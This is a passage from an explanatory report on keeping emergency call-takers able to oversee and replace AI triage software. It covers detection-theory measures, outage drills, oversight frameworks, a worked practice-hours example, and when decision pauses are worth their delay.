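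If people and software contribute independent evidence, the squares of their scores add up. In this example, people contribute 2.71 and the software 6.25, for a total of 8.96 and a combined score of 2.993. If the people just copied the software, the total would be only 6.25, and they would catch about 80 percent of errors instead of 91. Such a shortfall can reveal rubber-stamping that an agreement rate would miss, but it can also arise because people and software rely on the same evidence, or because the software gives a yes or no instead of a graded score.

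Repeating the software's own test on recent cases could reveal that the software had become worse without visibly failing, but the tests need to be large. With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, a score of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could easily be 1.2 or 2.1. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. The method relies on standard detection theory, but no emergency service is known to have adopted the full set of tests.

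#### Switching the software off on purpose

An outage drill tests things that recordings cannot, such as whether the fallback has enough people to answer the phones. Gan and Gan want these drills to cover the whole period until help arrives. A demonstration by the best shift with every resource available would prove little.

A call centre could practise working without the software's output, first in a simulator and then on a quiet night, while a colleague watched the hidden output and could restore it. The drill would record how long callers waited, which serious calls staff under-rated and when they had to ask for help. A separate exercise could have the software assign wrong codes to simulated calls and measure how long staff took to report the problem. In 1992, London's ambulance service could also have learned from an outage drill that its backup server would not take over.

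### Dividing the work between vendor and service

Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework separates the task itself, such as triaging a call, from overseeing it, and divides oversight into three layers. In a call centre, a call-taker or supervisor would correct individual outputs in real time. An analyst would look for patterns over many calls and have the software or procedures changed. A compliance officer would enforce the law and the contract. People at each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they cannot fix to another layer.

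The framework also lists conditions for this to work. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the skill, authority and willingness to act, and action must still be possible. Each kind of failure needs a different fix. For example, a wrong address might go uncorrected because the screen never showed the software's uncertainty, because the call-taker overlooked the warning, or because the ambulance was already too far away.

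Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a possible gap in responsibility between two designated overseers. The template is useful for finding such gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

Mitchell and colleagues divide their recommendations between developers and deployers. Developers would build in stopping points, limits on what an AI agent may do without approval, and a way for people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Deployers would provide practice without the AI, training, breaks, rotation and sensible incentives. Both would help monitor how well the oversight was working. An emergency service has to raise some of these points before it signs a contract, because once it has signed, it may be unable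 to make a vendor's product hide its advice.

Some of the monitoring methods that Mitchell and colleagues propose are new and untested, such as checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the metric without checking any better. They recommend using several safeguards together. Breaks and planted errors, for instance, still work when a tired reviewer doesn't realise that their judgement has deteriorated.

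### A call centre sets a floor

Suppose a call centre wants its 40 call-takers to be able to take over if it has to switch off its triage software. The following numbers are invented, but the method is Gan and Gan's.

The centre decides that, without the software, its staff must recognise at least 80 percent of calls about strokes, cardiac arrests and serious head injuries. During an outage, it will accept staff giving the highest priority to 20 percent of other calls. If it receives 200 other calls a day, about 40 callers will get a faster response than they need.

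This floor requires a d-prime of $0.842 + 0.842 = 1.683$, which is 2.83 when squared. In tests, untrained people score 0.25 on the squared scale, so training has to add the other 2.58.

The centre also needs a reserve to last until new training takes effect. If it uses the figures from Gan and Gan's retraining example, a loss of 10 percent a month and a delay of four months, it needs 1.372 times the minimum, or 3.54. In ordinary times, its staff must recognise about 87 percent of the serious calls without the software, so that they can still recognise 80 percent at the start of the last month before the new training.

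To stay at 3.54, the centre has to replace a tenth of it, or 0.354, every month. Assume that an hour of unaided triage with feedback adds 0.06. Each call-taker then needs

$$\frac{0.354}{0.06} \approx 5.9$$

hours of practice a month. For 40 people that is about 240 hours, which is 4 percent of their working time if each works 150 hours a month, or the equivalent of 1.6 full-time posts.

Every quarter, each call-taker spends an hour judging 20 recordings, half of them of serious calls. The pooled results cover 400 serious calls and 400 others, which gives d-prime a standard error of about 0.11. The centre's target of 1.95 is about two and a half standard errors above the floor of 1.68, so the test can usually distinguish the two. The actual uncertainty is somewhat larger because call-takers differ. Twenty recordings are far too few to judge one person, so the centre should not use individual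 results for discipline.

Quarterly tests alone would detect a lapse in practice too late. If staff stopped practising the day after a test, their skill would fall to the minimum acceptable level by the next one. The centre therefore checks practice hours every month and uses the tests to check whether those hours are enough to maintain skill. It also runs an outage drill once a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people lose only 5 percent of their skill a month, they need about two and a half hours of practice. If they lose 10 percent and an hour teaches them half as much as expected, they need nearly twelve hours. The centre should start with six hours and revise that figure once it has at least a year of its own results.

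### When seconds count

A pause before every decision could lead to deaths. During a cardiac arrest, for example, an extra ten seconds would delay chest compressions. If software detects a possible arrest, it should alert the call-taker immediately, even if the call-taker has not yet entered a priority. The service could also let the software raise the priority automatically and have a person reverse it later, provided the service could handle the false alarms.

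Pauses are easier to justify before a decision that delays help. Suppose that confirming a lower priority takes ten seconds and catches half of the wrong ones, and that each wrong one would have delayed an ambulance by 30 minutes. The pause saves more waiting than it causes if more than one in 90 of the lower priorities is wrong:

$$\frac{10}{0.5 \times 1800} = \frac{1}{90}$$

The true threshold may be lower, because patients who wrongly get a low priority are likely to be sicker than the rest. It may be higher on a busy night, when a ten-second pause on one call also delays everyone in the queue. A service that knew its own error rate could decide when to suspend the pause.

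### When there is nobody to spare

Six hours a month is a lot for a centre that already cannot fill its shifts. If the software hid its code until call-takers had entered their own, they would get some of the practice on live calls, with little time away from the phones. The centre would still need to find time for feedback, because without it people may only repeat their mistakes.

New Orleans's software agent saves two hours a day, which would give ten call-takers six hours each a month for practice. But those savings come mostly during surges, when nobody can leave to practise, so the centre would have to schedule practice for quieter times and pay for it. It should include that cost when it compares the price of the software with the cost of hiring more staff.

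A centre could also choose a lower floor, or arrange for a neighbouring centre that uses a different vendor to take its calls during an outage. If it can do none of these things, the software may still help callers on most days, but the centre should not tell its council that staff can take over when the software fails.
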